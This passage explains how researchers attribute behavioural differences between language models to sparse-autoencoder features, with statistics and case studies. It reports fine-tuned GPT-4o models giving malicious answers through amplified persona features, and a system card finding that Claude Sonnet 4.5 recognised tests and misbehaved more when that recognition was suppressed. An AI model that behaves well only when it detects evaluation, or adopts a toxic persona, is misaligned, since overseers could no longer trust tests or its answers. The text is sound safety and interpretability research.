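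To estimate how often exclusive features correspond to a behavioural difference, researchers would have to test a random sample of them. If none of 300 sampled features corresponded to one, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. Among the 9,262 interpretable features in the comparison of Llama and Qwen, up to about 90 could still correspond to a behavioural difference.

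Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish between lacking a representation and lacking a concept, which helps explain why so many candidate features fail. If Llama has a dedicated feature for hacking instructions and Qwen recognises them in a different way, Qwen lacks the representation but still has the concept, so a prediction that only Llama refuses such requests is false.

### Four links between a feature and a behaviour

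To attribute a behavioural difference to a feature, a researcher needs evidence for four links:

1. The feature's explanation predicts a difference. The researcher writes down which model should do what, and on which prompts, before looking at any replies.
2. The unmodified models differ as predicted on new prompts.
3. The feature's activation predicts on which prompts they differ.
4. Ablating the feature closes part of the gap, and ablating a matched random feature doesn't.

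A useful prediction also specifies cases where the models should not differ. If a feature represents declining to reproduce copyrighted lyrics, one model should refuse more requests for recent songs than the other, but not more requests for songs whose copyright has expired. Testing only recent songs could not distinguish this feature from a general tendency to refuse requests.

Testing the second link requires no access to the models' internals, so it makes sense to do this before any steering. If the two models behave alike, the feature may still reflect a real difference in their representations, but there is no difference in behaviour for it to explain.

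For the third link, the researcher should measure the feature's activation on the prompt, before the model starts to answer. A feature whose top examples are all refusals will be active while the model is refusing, so its average over the whole conversation will predict refusals even if it played no part in the decision to refuse. The researcher should also compare prompts on the same topic, because a feature for song lyrics will predict a difference in behaviour on a set of prompts that mixes lyrics with cooking questions.

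A feature that predicts a behaviour poorly may still help cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores based on activations with the measured effects of ablation. It proves that a probe can miss a feature's entire effect if the ablation changes only tokens the probe doesn't read. For example, a feature might act on the second word of a request while the researcher measures its activation on the last word.

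### How much of the gap closes

Let $a$ be the rate of the behaviour in the model with the feature, $b$ the rate in the other model, and $c$ the first model's rate after ablation. The share of the gap that closes is

$$G=\frac{a-c}{a-b}$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 60% of one model's replies and 10% of the other's. Ablating the candidate feature in the first model lowers its rate to 25%, which closes 70% of the 50-point gap. Ablating a random feature of similar frequency and size lowers the rate only to 58%, which closes 4% of the gap. Most of the candidate's effect is therefore specific to that feature.

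How precise the 70% is depends on the number of prompts. If each of $n$ prompts gets one reply per condition and the conditions are independent, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-G)^2s_a^2+G^2s_b^2+s_c^2}}{a-b},\qquad s_a^2=\frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

with $s_b^2$ and $s_c^2$ defined in the same way. This gives the following 95% intervals:

| Prompts | Gap closed by the candidate (estimate 70%) | Gap closed by the random feature (estimate 4%) |
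|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% to 106% | −45% to 53% |
| 100 | 50% to 90% | −23% to 31% |
| 300 | 59% to 81% | −11% to 19% |
| 1,000 | 64% to 76% | −4% to 12% |

Jiralerspong and Bricken use 30 prompts per test. At that sample size, the difference between 25% and 58% would still be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the candidate feature almost certainly has a larger effect than the random feature. But it could explain anywhere from a third of the gap to all of it.

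In practice, each condition uses the same prompts, so the results are correlated. Resampling whole prompts, together with all their replies, accounts for this correlation.

Dividing an ablation's effect by the original gap between the models is useless when that gap is small. With 100 prompts and rates of 15% and 10%, the gap is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.7, so the true gap could easily be zero. Dividing by such an uncertain number can make almost any ablation appear to explain the whole gap.

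One random feature is also a weak control, because another might close 20% of the gap. Repeating the ablation with 50 matched features shows how unusual 70% is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a matched random control mandatory for its own interventions on fine-tuned models, and criticises correlational evidence without a null comparison.

### Backup mechanisms and general damage

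Ablation can underestimate a feature's role if a second feature, which normally contributes nothing to the behaviour, acts as a backup when the first is missing. Ablating the first might lower the rate only from 60% to 55%, closing 10% of the gap, even though the first feature produces the behaviour in every reply when nothing is ablated. Ablating both might lower it to 10%. A researcher can look for backups by checking which other features become more active after the first ablation, then ablating those too.

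General damage causes the opposite error. If ablation turns 40% of all replies into nonsense, and the judge counts nonsense as not showing the behaviour, the rate falls from 60% to 36%. This closes 48% of the gap, even though the behaviour is as common as before among the coherent replies. Incoherent replies therefore need their own category. A matched random ablation helps only if it does about as much damage as ablating the candidate.

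More specific damage is harder to detect. If ablation removes the model's ability to recognise song lyrics, the model will refuse fewer requests for lyrics, but only because it no longer understands those requests. Asking it to identify or describe the songs would reveal the damage.

Ablation can also close more than 100% of the gap. If it lowers one model's refusal rate from 60% to 2% when the other model's rate is 10%, it closes 116% of the gap and has removed something that the other model's behaviour probably depends on too. The feature may be a general refusal mechanism that both models have but use at different rates. It could still help explain the gap, but the result would be poor evidence that only one model has it.

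### The copyright-refusal feature

The best example of an unexpected difference in the two comparisons is a GPT-OSS-20B feature for refusals on copyright grounds. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political features, but they hadn't known that GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model treated copyrighted text differently. The feature's explanation is specific enough to predict a difference in behaviour, because it describes replies that refuse to reproduce creative works, particularly song lyrics.

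Anthropic's evaluation used 30 requests for passages from well-known songs, books and films, and 30 harmless questions, such as how to water houseplants. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's unmodified model readily attempts to produce copyrighted material when asked, while the unmodified GPT-OSS often refuses. This qualitative description supports the second link, though a refusal rate for each model would show how large the gap is.

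One of the 30 requests is for the first line of *The Great Gatsby*, which has been out of copyright in the United States since 2021. More requests for public-domain texts would make a good control. If GPT-OSS refused them as often as the others, it would probably be responding to any request for a famous text.

The researchers didn't test the third link, whether the feature's activation on a request predicts a refusal. This matters because the feature's top examples include refusals, so it might activate only once a refusal has begun.

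Steering provides some evidence for the fourth link. Subtracting the direction reduced refusals, but coherence also fell sharply, so general damage to the model is a serious alternative explanation. In one published example, the steered model offers to write a passage and asks whether the user would like it, without either refusing or complying. A judge who rates only refusal would probably count this response as a success.

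Adding the direction gives clearer evidence about what the feature does. When someone asks how photosynthesis works, the steered model's output includes a check on whether an explanation might be under copyright, a conclusion that it can give one, and then a normal answer. So the direction seems to introduce copyright as a consideration, which only sometimes leads to a refusal. To find out how much of the difference between the two models the direction explains, researchers would need to ablate it in GPT-OSS, count incoherent replies separately and compare the result with matched random ablations.

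### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from a behaviour they already knew. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while models that they fine-tuned on correct answers did not. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on part of its original training text:

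1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 evaluation prompts and computed how much each feature's average activation had increased.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.
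4. They subtracted the ten directions in the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

None of these features is specific to a fine-tuned model, since the autoencoder learned them without any activations from fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o acquired the personas in its original training and that fine-tuning amplified them. If so, the models differ greatly in behaviour because of features they share, and a search restricted to features with a zero base norm could miss the cause.

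The evidence for the third link is unusually good, at least for comparisons between models. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning datasets. The activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, because the score did rise with more bad data. But in an audit with only one model, the same result could be a false alarm. Separating whole models also doesn't establish that the feature could predict which individual replies would be misaligned, which is harder.

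The main reason for caution about the size of the effects is that the same 44 prompts were used to rank the features, choose the ten strongest and measure their effects. The measured effects are therefore probably somewhat too large, and measuring them on new prompts would correct this. The 990 rejected candidates are still a useful comparison, because they were also more active after fine-tuning but steered the model less effectively.

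A single misalignment score also hides differences between behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Calculating the share of the gap separately for each behaviour would therefore make sense, since removing one persona feature might close most of the gap in illegal advice and hardly any of the gap in accuracy.

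Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its earlier version can also pick out features that reflect the subject of the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instead compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. If both models have learned to talk more about medicine, the medical features cancel out and those related to misalignment remain.

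The two studies test different parts of the chain:

| Link | Jiralerspong and Bricken, copyright refusal | Wang and colleagues, misaligned personas |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the feature | Yes, the feature came first | No, the behaviour came first |
| Gap between unmodified models | Yes, with 30 requests | Yes, with 44 prompts |
| Activation predicts the gap | No | Yes, between models |
| Removal closes the gap | Partly: fewer refusals, but much less coherent text | Partly: less misalignment, with at most 10% incoherent answers |

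Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because the behaviour was common and simple for a model to grade, and the fine-tuning was short. They also ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without using the evaluation prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor might have found them without knowing the behaviour. How to test the causal role of such features without a known behaviour is still an unsolved problem.

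### Model diffing in system cards

Developers also use model diffing in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. For *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers used the method to track signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. They found that its internal representations of evaluation scenarios became more salient during training, which raised the question of whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them.

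The researchers tested this by suppressing the representations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic adds that the model's alignment was still at least comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better.

If an earlier model misbehaves in 20% of tests and the new one in 5%, rising to 11% under suppression, recognising tests would account for 6 of the 15 percentage points of improvement, or 40%. Anthropic's comparison implies a share usually below 100%, which fits its conclusion that several mechanisms probably contributed. Incomplete suppression would make the share too low, and general damage to the model could make it too high.

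The card also examines the third link. Features related to evaluation awareness predicted, slightly better than chance, whether the model would remark on being tested and whether it would misbehave. The researchers repeated the analysis on the prompts alone, so that the features couldn't simply reflect what the model had already written. The predictions became weaker but remained above chance. The features also had some power to predict misbehaviour in replies where the model did not mention being tested. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation between trials.

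Even a confirmed causal effect can have more than one explanation. Anthropic points out that the result doesn't require strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Suppressing the representation would have the same effect on behaviour in both cases.

Other cards suggest that such analyses are becoming a regular part of testing. One from Anthropic has separate sections on unsupervised model diffing, targeted monitoring of features and the suppression of evaluation awareness. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A clear difference inside a model can therefore have little effect on its behaviour.

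As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to frontier models, so these cards are not evidence of how well the method works on the largest models.
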